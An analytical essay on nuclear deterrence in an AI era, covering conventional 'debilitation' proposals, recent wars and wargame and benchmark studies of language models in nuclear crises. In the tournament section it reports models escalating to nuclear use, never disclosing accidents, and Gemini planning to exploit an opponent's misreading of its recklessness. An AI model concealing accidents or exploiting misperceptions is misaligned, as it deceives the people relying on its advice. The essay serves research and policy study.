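The prospect of certain and permanent destruction encourages caution. Suppose a government values a border province at 10. Taking it would mean losses of 4 in ordinary fighting and a 2 per cent chance of escalation to a nuclear war, with losses of 5,000. The expected loss is 104 (4 + 0.02 × 5,000), so the government leaves the province alone. If the worst outcome were instead a wave of cyberattacks and drone strikes with losses of 50, and the chance of it were 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 9 (4 + 0.1 × 50). That is less than the province is worth, so the government would have a reason to attack.

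Even with this restraint, nuclear deterrence may not be better overall. If milder weapons led to one large war every ten years, and each war did 50 units of damage, the average would be 5 units a year. A nuclear war that did 5,000 units of damage would produce the same average if its yearly chance were 1 in 1,000. On this measure, nuclear deterrence is better only if the real chance is lower than that.

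We can't tell from history which of them is right. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1 in 1,000, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 93 per cent, and at 1 in 100 it would still have been about 46 per cent. Herzog (2025), in *Getting Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*, objects that defenders of deterrence treat the absence of war as proof that it works and play down close calls that ended well through luck.

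Repairable damage can also make a war easier to end. A government that has shut down its enemy's power grid can offer to restore it in return for a withdrawal, while one that has destroyed a city can only offer not to destroy another. Weapons with reversible effects are therefore useful for bargaining during a war, but the fear of irreversible effects does more to prevent the war from starting.

### Whether non-nuclear forces could assure destruction

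Some writers hope that AI could make non-nuclear weapons frightening enough to replace nuclear ones. *Imagining Deterrence Without Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, proposes "mutually assured debilitation", in which each country would threaten to paralyse the other's armed forces with cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, drones and missiles. AI would find the targets and coordinate the strikes, which might disable leaders' command posts, communications and supply lines within minutes. It would also help hidden drones and uncrewed vehicles survive an attack and retaliate when ordered.

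Experts disagree about conventional deterrence. Tom Sauer (2025) suggests that modern conventional weapons could eventually replace nuclear arsenals. Using nuclear weapons would violate humanitarian law, he argues, so threats to use them may be hard to believe. Ayson and Leah, who examined deterrence in a world without nuclear weapons, think deterrence could be difficult even with new conventionally armed missiles, though some of the psychological effects associated with nuclear weapons might persist. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing nuclear weapons in nuclear deterrence*, make a more limited case for conventional counterforce in America's East Asian alliances, partly because relying too much on nuclear weapons may worsen tensions with China.

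One obstacle is the amount of destruction required. A small attack drone might carry 3.2 kilograms of explosive, so it would take about 31 million of them to match the energy of a 100-kiloton warhead. Accurate drones need far less energy to destroy a particular aircraft or transformer, but destroying a society with them would take a very long campaign. On the night of 13–14 May 2026, Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine, by President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's count, in what was then described as its largest air attack of the war. Ukraine did not surrender after the attack, which killed 27 people.

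Losing power and water could kill many more people than the explosions that cut them off, but only if the damage wasn't repaired quickly. Suppose an attacker disables 5 per cent of the working power grid each day, and engineers restore 20 per cent of the broken part each day. The share out of service settles at 20 per cent, which is the daily rate of damage divided by the sum of the damage and repair rates (0.05 ÷ 0.25). If spare transformers run out and the repair rate falls to 2 per cent, the share out of service rises to about 71 per cent. Non-nuclear forces could therefore cause something close to assured destruction if they could keep attacking for months and prevent repairs, whereas a nuclear force can do it in an hour and doesn't have to survive afterwards.

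The threat is also less certain. Luisa Rodriguez notes in her summary of the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani that nobody can test a malware campaign on its actual target. The Strategist suggests that AI would let countries threaten devastating retaliation without revealing everything they could do. That secrecy would weaken the deterrent, as with Perimeter.

A deeper problem with mutually assured debilitation is its choice of targets. MAD depends on retaliatory forces being safe from attack, whereas The Strategist proposes making an aggressor fear that its military infrastructure would be paralysed before it could attack. If both countries could do that to each other, each would have a reason to strike first, as in Wohlstetter's gun duel.

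The proposal can avoid this problem only if some forces are vulnerable and others are not. Each country's tanks, supply depots and air bases could be open to attack while its drones and cyber units stayed hidden. Neither country could then stop the other from retaliating, and both would lose their ability to fight a conventional war. That would be a real balance, but it would require the same AI that finds supply depots to miss hidden drones. The attacks would also have to spare nuclear forces. The Strategist's list of targets includes leaders and communications, which may also control nuclear weapons. A government whose army has just stopped working has an additional reason to use those weapons.

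The Strategist acknowledges that countries might start cyber conflicts or launch strategic strikes with less thought than they would give to nuclear war. Mutually assured debilitation could still discourage some invasions, since the invading army might lose its fuel and communications on the first day. But it would work more like a strong conventional defence than like MAD, and governments would keep nuclear weapons in case it failed.

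### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons can make smaller wars more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in a 1960s essay that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable peace becomes at lower levels of violence, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If both governments are sure that neither will risk national destruction, either may think it safe to fight over a border. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart had written in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. Snyder thought that MAD might even make governments less reluctant to use a few nuclear weapons.

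Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions of the theory. The red-line model assumes that fear of nuclear war limits smaller conflicts, and that both governments know roughly where the limit is, so they can fight below it with little danger. The brinkmanship model assumes that every such conflict carries some risk of nuclear war that nobody can remove, and that governments may exploit this risk to frighten each other into concessions.

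Johnson believes that the ceiling is an illusion and that AI makes relying on it more dangerous. AI-enabled weapons leave leaders less time to calm a crisis, make fast-moving battles more confusing, and create new risks of accidents and misread signals. Better warning software wouldn't necessarily help. Johnson borrows Robert Jervis's analogy that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer, because drivers would go faster to be just as intimidating.

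Johnson illustrates the argument with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In the first, set in 2030, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese uncrewed vessel at 06:30. An American AI system detects suspicious movements of Chinese mobile missiles and recommends a show of force, and the White House sends a bomber at 07:25. A Chinese AI system classifies the American activity as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders approve a conventional strike at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and millions die in the exchange that follows. The people who authorise the attacks rely on two systems that react to each other.

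In the second, Chinese drones supporting an invasion of Taiwan lose contact with their controllers and attack an American aircraft carrier without orders. The United States bombs a naval base on Hainan that houses Chinese missile submarines in response. China believes the Americans are trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. It strikes bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii to disable electronics and signal resolve.

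Johnson offers these stories as illustrations rather than predictions and accepts that commanders might have gained more time. He chose every event, so the stories can't show how likely such a war is. The last step in the first story is the least convincing, since a president with secure submarines doesn't need to answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons in five minutes. In the second, drones start the fight, but people make it a nuclear crisis by choosing to bomb a submarine base. An order never to attack such bases might do more to prevent the disaster than a ban on autonomous drones.

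The effect of AI also depends on whether leaders recognise the danger, which is greatest when AI has made nuclear escalation more likely and they don't realise it. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from a small war and lose 5,000 from a nuclear one. If it puts the chance of escalation at 0.1 per cent, its expected loss is 5, so fighting looks worthwhile. But if AI has raised the true chance to 1 per cent, the expected loss is 50, five times the gain. A government that knew this wouldn't fight, and AI would then have made small wars rarer.

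Evidence for the paradox is limited. Johnson notes that most studies rely on two pairs of rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. Countries that already fight each other may be the ones that build nuclear weapons, in which case the weapons may not cause the fighting. In an earlier article, *Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson described AI as amplifying older trends towards faster and more entangled warfare, which would probably have continued without it. So even if small wars become more dangerous, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed.

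### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins took off from trucks inside Russia and attacked bombers on the ground. Ukraine called the operation Spiderweb and said it used 117 drones. One of its targets, Belaya air base in Siberia, is about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine.

Estimates of the losses differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia’s rear* claims that the aircraft hit were worth over $7 billion. Breaking Defense (2025) reported lower counts from analysts using public images and doubted that the public would ever get a full accounting. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) and The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) also give much lower totals. Horowitz noted at the time that Russia's defence ministry admitted damage to several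 aircraft but disputed the extent. EurAsian Times' *Less Than 10 Russian Bombers Destroyed In Ukraine’s “Shock Attack”* reports other Russian claims.

| Source of the figure | Claimed or estimated losses |
|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 aircraft hit |
| Analysts cited by Breaking Defense | 10–20 aircraft hit |
| Liang | 11 bombers and one cargo aircraft destroyed |
| The Insider | 12–14 bombers out of service, at least temporarily |
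| Russian claims in EurAsian Times | Fewer than 10 bombers destroyed; most aircraft hit were already defunct |

AI played a small part in the attack. Remote pilots in Ukraine launched the drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Target-recognition software could take over if a drone lost its connection, and Ukrainian engineers had trained it on old bombers in a museum. The security service's announcement doesn't mention AI. People smuggled the drones into Russia, hired the truck drivers and chose the targets.

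The drones struck several bases almost simultaneously, but the attack took about a year and a half to prepare, and much of it failed. A truck bound for a fifth base caught fire and exploded, and drones at another base hit only grass. Liang found confirmed losses at only two bases. The attack was still a great success for a country trying to reduce air raids, but the same result would be poor for anyone hoping to destroy an entire nuclear arsenal at once.

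The operation did hit nuclear forces. Seven of the aircraft it destroyed were Tu-95MS bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and counted towards New START limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia had roughly 52 of these bombers, though it considered the figure very uncertain, so the attack destroyed about 13 per cent of them. Russia's missile submarines, silos and mobile launchers were untouched, so the attack came nowhere near removing its second-strike force.

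Much of the damage was also permanent. Russia no longer builds the Tu-95MS, so it can't replace the lost aircraft. It moved many surviving bombers to the Far East, and The Insider estimates that a typical mission against Ukraine now takes 23 hours of flying, up from four or five. The engines are reportedly limited to 200 hours a year, which a bomber would use up in eight or nine missions. A cheap drone can therefore do irreparable damage to a country's forces but not to the country itself.

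Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though its published doctrine allows for nuclear use after attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to respond. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so fear of Ukrainian nuclear retaliation can't explain this restraint. Russia may have held back because its submarines and missiles were safe, because the bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine and were therefore an ordinary military target, or because nuclear use would have alarmed China and the United States. Three days later, Presidents Trump and Putin discussed the attack for 75 minutes, and Putin said Russia would retaliate.

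The retaliation was conventional and the war continued. By The Insider's count, Russia's air attacks rose from about 90 drones and missiles a day in January 2025 to 140 in August. The war escalated but stayed below the nuclear threshold, which fits the red-line model. However, the case is a weak test of that model because only one of the two countries had nuclear weapons.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

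The fighting between India and Pakistan is a better test, since both have nuclear weapons. Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites it described as militant camps, and the two air forces fought a large battle, each staying on its own side of the border. Both countries then attacked each other's military bases with drones and missiles until they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

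The losses are disputed. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian fighters and later raised the figure to six. India admitted losing some aircraft but gave no number. In August its air force chief claimed that India had shot down five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

AI seems to have had a supporting role. India used Israeli-designed drones that can circle an area and home in on radar signals, and Indian officers later said AI-assisted software had helped combine intelligence. There is no public evidence that AI on either side decided to widen the conflict.

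Even so, the fighting escalated in only four days from strikes on alleged militant camps to strikes on major air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near Pakistan's military headquarters and the organisation that manages its nuclear arsenal. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. His figure may not be exact, but missiles fired over such short distances leave very little time to decide. The missile was an ordinary cruise missile, and software can't determine what kind of warhead a missile carries any better than a radar operator can.

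Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear weapons. Pakistan announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls its arsenal, but its defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. It is unclear whether this was confusion or a deliberate signal.

Several things could explain the ceasefire. American officials spoke to both governments, and Trump took credit for it. India insisted that its senior officers had agreed to it directly with Pakistan's over an existing military telephone line. Both governments could also tell their citizens that they had won.

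The conflict supports Snyder's basic idea, because two nuclear powers fought without either risking an all-out war, but it doesn't show which version of the theory is right. The fighting stopped below the nuclear threshold, which fits the red-line model, but it may have stopped because each day made the threshold feel closer, as the brinkmanship model would suggest. India's strikes in 2025 went further than its raids of 2016 and 2019. If leaders conclude from each crisis that they can safely go a little further next time, they may not learn where the threshold is until they have crossed it.

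### What survival can and can't prove

AI had a larger role in the 2026 war with Iran, where it supported American intelligence and planning. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so American leaders did not have to fear that fast conventional strikes would provoke Iranian nuclear retaliation. Nothing in the public record suggests that American forces attacked anyone's nuclear arsenal. The war can't show whether a nuclear-armed enemy under the same attack would have waited before using its nuclear weapons. MAD never existed between the two countries, so it can't explain the war's limits.

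Of these conflicts, only the one between India and Pakistan involved nuclear powers on both sides, and AI did little in it that radar, guided missiles and human analysts could not have done. No two nuclear powers have yet fought each other with the AI-driven forces in Johnson's stories. Even if three such crises ended without nuclear use, that would prove little, because it would happen about half the time if each crisis had a 20 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51).

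The outcome of a crisis also doesn't show how close it came to disaster. A war in which nobody considered using nuclear weapons and one in which an officer had 30 seconds to identify a missile both count as wars without nuclear use. Historians could tell them apart with records of what the sensors reported, which forces went on alert and what advice leaders received. Governments usually keep those records secret for decades, by which time the software will have changed many times.

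## What simulated crises show

Researchers also study simulated crises, in which they can record every decision. In a wargame, players face a crisis, decide what to do and learn what happens next. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that a government could control nuclear escalation.

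A single wargame can show that a route to nuclear war exists. If researchers run the same crisis many times and change one thing, they can also see whether the change affects what players do. They can't find out how likely a real war is, because they choose the crisis and the players know that nobody will die.

A simulated crisis can test how leaders might react to AI by having people make decisions while facing a rival whose forces use it. AI models can also make the decisions, in which case the simulation tests the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, since a wargame exists to study human judgement. Because people still control nuclear weapons, games between models are relevant to nuclear stability mainly for what they show about the advice such models might give.

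### People facing a rival with AI

*Algorithmic Stability* describes two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green State, which had promised to defend its small ally, Orange State, against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

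The organisers divided the players at random into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. The other knew that Purple used AI, but not how extensively or for what purposes. Everything else was the same, including Purple's scripted moves. Purple began with a territorial dispute, then fired missiles at Orange's bases. Finally, it attacked Green itself, hitting early-warning radars and satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

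The two groups mostly behaved alike. They showed no statistically significant difference in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures, how forceful their first responses were, which parts of Purple's forces they chose to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Players in both groups saw the crisis as a contest between human leaders and looked for ways to talk to them. CSIS concludes that human decisions remain central to strategy and that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it.

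In the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI made limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who didn't know hit harder, though only with conventional weapons. They hoped a decisive blow would end the crisis and make up for their lack of information. If real leaders behaved the same way, secrecy about military AI would make conventional wars more violent.

These results are too weak to show that AI has little effect. Each group had only about 14 players. Even if ignorance of Purple's AI had raised the share of players choosing some risky option from 40 to 70 per cent, a study of this size would have failed to detect the difference more often than not. The one clear difference could also be due to chance. CSIS reports at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent significance level have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least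 one false positive (1 − 0.95^6).

The design also limits the conclusion. Purple had AI in both groups, so the games compared known AI with unknown AI. They didn't test a rival without AI, and CSIS recommends adding a group that faces one. Because Purple followed a script, its forces couldn't react to Green's at machine speed, so a flash war could not have occurred.

The players' choice of targets is more informative because they explained it. Some who knew about Purple's AI wanted to disrupt the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Those leaders might have read such an attack as an attempt to stop them from retaliating. CSIS warns that blinding a rival could set off an automated response like that of the Soviet Dead Hand.

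The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a more recent game, in which people from NATO countries played an Arctic crisis against an AI model that made Russia's decisions each turn. The designers gave the model weighted priorities, including limits on escalation. It kept up enough pressure to shape the crisis, so such a model could be useful for training officials. But the designers had written in its reasons for restraint, so its behaviour partly reflected their view of Russia.

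### A tournament between AI models

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed test of AI models as national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three large language models played both sides of a nuclear crisis: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

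The two imaginary countries resembled the Cold War superpowers around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario, and whichever side was ahead at that point won.

Each turn went as follows:

1. Both models assessed the situation, including how far they could trust the opponent.
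2. They predicted the opponent's next action.
3. They announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and updated the score.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave the actions values from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions. The game's score stood for territory or any other advantage that one side could gain only at the other's expense. The side that took the more escalatory action gained points in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values, and a five-point lead won the game outright.

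Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. The program told that model the change was an accident, but the opponent saw only the more severe action.

### What "95 per cent" means

Press reports said that the models had used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for military targets on a battlefield, was used in 20 of the 21 games. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Payne reports that both sides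 made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games and that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent, so the press reports do not appear to have confused threats with attacks. The exception to tactical use was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear signal in 40 turns.

The figure for nuclear use may still be slightly too high, because Payne counts every action ranked 450 or above as crossing the tactical threshold. Limited nuclear use is ranked 450, but threats to destroy the enemy's cities rank higher, at 850 and 950. A model that made such a threat without firing a nuclear weapon would therefore count as having used one.

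The table shows how far each model escalated. Each percentage is a share of the model's 14 appearances, where a game against itself counts as two.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least nuclear signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| At least the tactical threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| At least a threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

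The last row overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. It never chose all-out nuclear war, but in two games it chose slightly less extreme actions that accidents raised to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. A critique on an online forum, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's accidents could only make actions more severe and that his totals count the resulting actions as the models' choices.

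Counting by game also makes rare choices look common. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once (1 − 0.98^31). According to the forum critique, Payne's data show that even the most aggressive model reached the tactical threshold in at most 11 per cent of its actions. If each decision had an 11 per cent chance, the share of games would be about 97 per cent. The models may therefore have seldom chosen nuclear use on any particular turn, even though almost every game included it.

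That is still a high rate of nuclear use. In the wargame about cyber exploits, most groups of human players finished both crises without launching a nuclear weapon. But the two games had different rules, so we can't use them to measure how much more aggressive the models were than people.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, though a losing model might reduce the level of violence. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of all actions.

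### What a deadline changed

The games with deadlines come closest to testing whether lost decision time makes nuclear use more likely. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight of its games with a deadline. The average rank of its actions rose from 78 in open-ended games, roughly a major conventional attack, to 200 in games with a deadline, which falls between moving tactical nuclear weapons forward and detonating one as a demonstration. Against the other models, it lost every open-ended game but won three-quarters of those with a deadline.

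In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind when the last turn began. It reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and that it would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

Such a lopsided result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the deadline had made no difference and the appearances were independent, a split this extreme would have occurred about three times in a thousand. But the deadline strongly affected only GPT-5.2. With a deadline, the average rank of Claude's actions rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. Both models already escalated about as much without a deadline as GPT-5.2 did with one.

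Payne warns that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models' government faced destruction or the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 may have responded to those threats as well as to the deadline. Payne mentions early rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the program did not enforce a deadline. Those rounds support his explanation, but they are not among the nine open-ended games he analyses. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

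The deadline also limited only the number of turns. GPT-5.2 could reason for as long on the last turn as on the first, so its position was closer to that of a government that has days to think but expects to lose a conventional war than to that of a president with seven minutes to respond to incoming missiles. If models used as advisers behaved as GPT-5.2 did, they would be most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons to a government facing defeat, which may be when its leaders are already most tempted to use them.

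### Threats, trust and accidents

Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Payne found that opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. For actions at or above the tactical threshold, his main text gives 18 per cent, while a table in his appendix gives 14 per cent, or four cases out of 28. With so few cases, one case changes the result by almost four percentage points. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary for general readers, applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical nuclear use, which doesn't match his paper. On any of these figures, opponents usually responded to nuclear use by fighting on at the same level or escalating.

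These numbers provide little evidence about whether MAD prevents wars. Every game began with a crisis already under way, and the models used nuclear weapons mostly to gain ground. Schelling and Waltz were concerned instead with the threat to retaliate if attacked. When that threat works, no attack occurs, so a count of responses to nuclear attacks can't include its successes.

Payne also argues that believable threats sped up conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's credibility high, and the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap" because both sides escalated confidently, although under deterrence theory they should have held back.

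The evidence for this trap is thin. When GPT-5.2 played itself, credibility was also high on both sides, but the game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon. When Gemini played itself, the two sides distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn. These are only three games, and each used a different scenario.

The results make more sense if they depend on how each side expects the other to behave. GPT-5.2's opponents in the open-ended games expected it to hold back, so they escalated further. Claude's opponent, another copy of Claude, had reason to expect an attack. MAD requires each side to believe both that the other will retaliate if attacked and that it won't strike first, and neither pairing produced that combination.

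There were 46 accidents across 18 games, and the models handled them badly. The program prompted models to consider telling their opponents when an escalation had been unintended, but none did. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to exploit that impression. Opposing models treated accidents as evidence of hostile intent.

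The game's design partly explains this silence. An opponent could not check a claim that an attack was accidental, so a truthful explanation might not have helped. American and Chinese officials would face the same problem when using their new channel for AI incidents. But people at least sometimes try to explain an accident, and an AI adviser that never suggested doing so would make the channel less useful.

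### Why the models escalated

Payne's scoring rule rewarded escalation. On any turn, the side that took the more severe action gained ground, and a model that offered a concession lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but dead citizens and ruined cities did not affect the score. The rules even favoured being the first to use a nuclear weapon, because until one side had done so, a threat to destroy cities gained no more ground than an ordinary nuclear threat.

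Most importantly for MAD, a first strike could win the game. The game recorded mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A side that chose it alone gained territory, and if that put it five points ahead, the game ended before the other side could retaliate. According to the forum critique, both of GPT-5.2's accidental all-out attacks immediately ended the game. The tournament therefore didn't reproduce mutually assured destruction and was closer to Wohlstetter's gun duel.

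The instructions also pushed the models to escalate. In the first-strike scenario, they stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In the alliance scenario, they stated that backing down would lose the country its allies. Beta's leader had a reputation for unpredictability and dramatic gestures, so a model playing him might escalate simply to stay in character.

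Payne replies that the models behaved very differently after reading the same instructions, and that each model played both countries. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but the instructions could still have made all of them more aggressive.

Another explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and share their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie admit that they can't confirm this, because it is hard to tell why a model makes a particular choice.

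Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games came from a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust it to give more answers like the highly rated ones. He thinks this made the model reluctant to escalate but did not prevent it from escalating. Even when GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes, it described them as limited to military targets. Payne has no access to OpenAI's training records, so his explanation is also a guess. If he is right, developers could change a model's behaviour in a crisis by changing its training, and results for one version might not apply to the next.

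The tournament also left out much of what restrains a real leader, such as generals who refuse orders, allies who protest, and voters who object. Simulated advisers might not have added much restraint. In an earlier comparison of language models with national security experts, the discussions the models simulated were unnaturally harmonious. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions.

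### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Models have also escalated under rules other than Payne's. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of older models. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models lead invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, with arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario.

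The benchmark is a much larger test with a simpler design. Benjamin Jensen, who also led the CSIS games, developed it with colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the rest were about arms control, whether to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, added sentences to some prompts, and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend an action. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

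The escalation questions offered five choices: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The models had no opponent and received no score. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

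Jensen and colleagues consider this consistent with the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that governments have observed since 1945. Payne found little sign of the taboo in his models. Part of the disagreement comes from how each study counts, since a choice that makes up 2 per cent of decisions could still appear in nearly half of long games. The rest may come from the set-up, because Payne's models could win a game with a nuclear strike, while a model answering one question gains nothing by recommending one.

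GPT-5.2 was the only model tested in both studies. In the benchmark, telling it that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised its rate of nuclear threats and use by 4.2 percentage points. This agrees with Payne's finding that pressure makes GPT-5.2 more likely to escalate, but the effect was far smaller than the change between his open-ended and deadline games. The benchmark had no deadline, no losing position and no history of earlier moves, any of which could account for the difference.

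Each of the studies also found large differences between models. In the benchmark, a model's behaviour in a crisis didn't predict its answers to other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The question format may explain some refusals. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

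### Why one answer isn't enough

The benchmark's most worrying result for anyone seeking advice is that the models often answered the same prompt differently. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's model did so on 42 per cent of prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 per cent.

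An officer who asked only once would not notice this, and even testing might miss it. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat in a particular crisis, five trials will produce no such recommendation about a third of the time (0.8^5). A consistent model is also not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model in escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

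The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31 per cent when the decision-maker was North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But planners who ask a model to play North Korea in an exercise may overestimate how readily the country would threaten them, which can increase the fear of being attacked first.

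Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models', so no one can say whether 8 or 23 per cent is too high, or whether experts would give the same answer each time if asked five times.

### From giving orders to giving advice

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He put models in command in his simulations because that was the simplest way to study their reasoning. The benchmark's models gave recommendations, but no leader received them. Neither study measured how far a model's advice changes a person's decision, which is what would matter most in a real crisis.

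The effect of a model's advice would depend on the leader as much as on the model. Suppose leaders acting alone would make a nuclear threat in 5 per cent of crises, and a model would recommend a threat in 20 per cent. If leaders followed the model half the time and their own judgement otherwise, they would make threats in about 12.5 per cent of crises. If they used the model only to find objections to their own plans, it might make them more cautious. The armed forces would also add their own instructions, secret documents and software to the models they use, so those models may behave differently from the versions researchers can test.

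Models could be useful in a crisis without recommending anything. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests using them to explore where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders could contain it. Panda and Reddie propose using them to write scenarios for human wargames, suggest how an adversary might respond, and search the records afterwards for patterns. A bad suggestion does less harm in these roles because people have time to question it before anyone acts.

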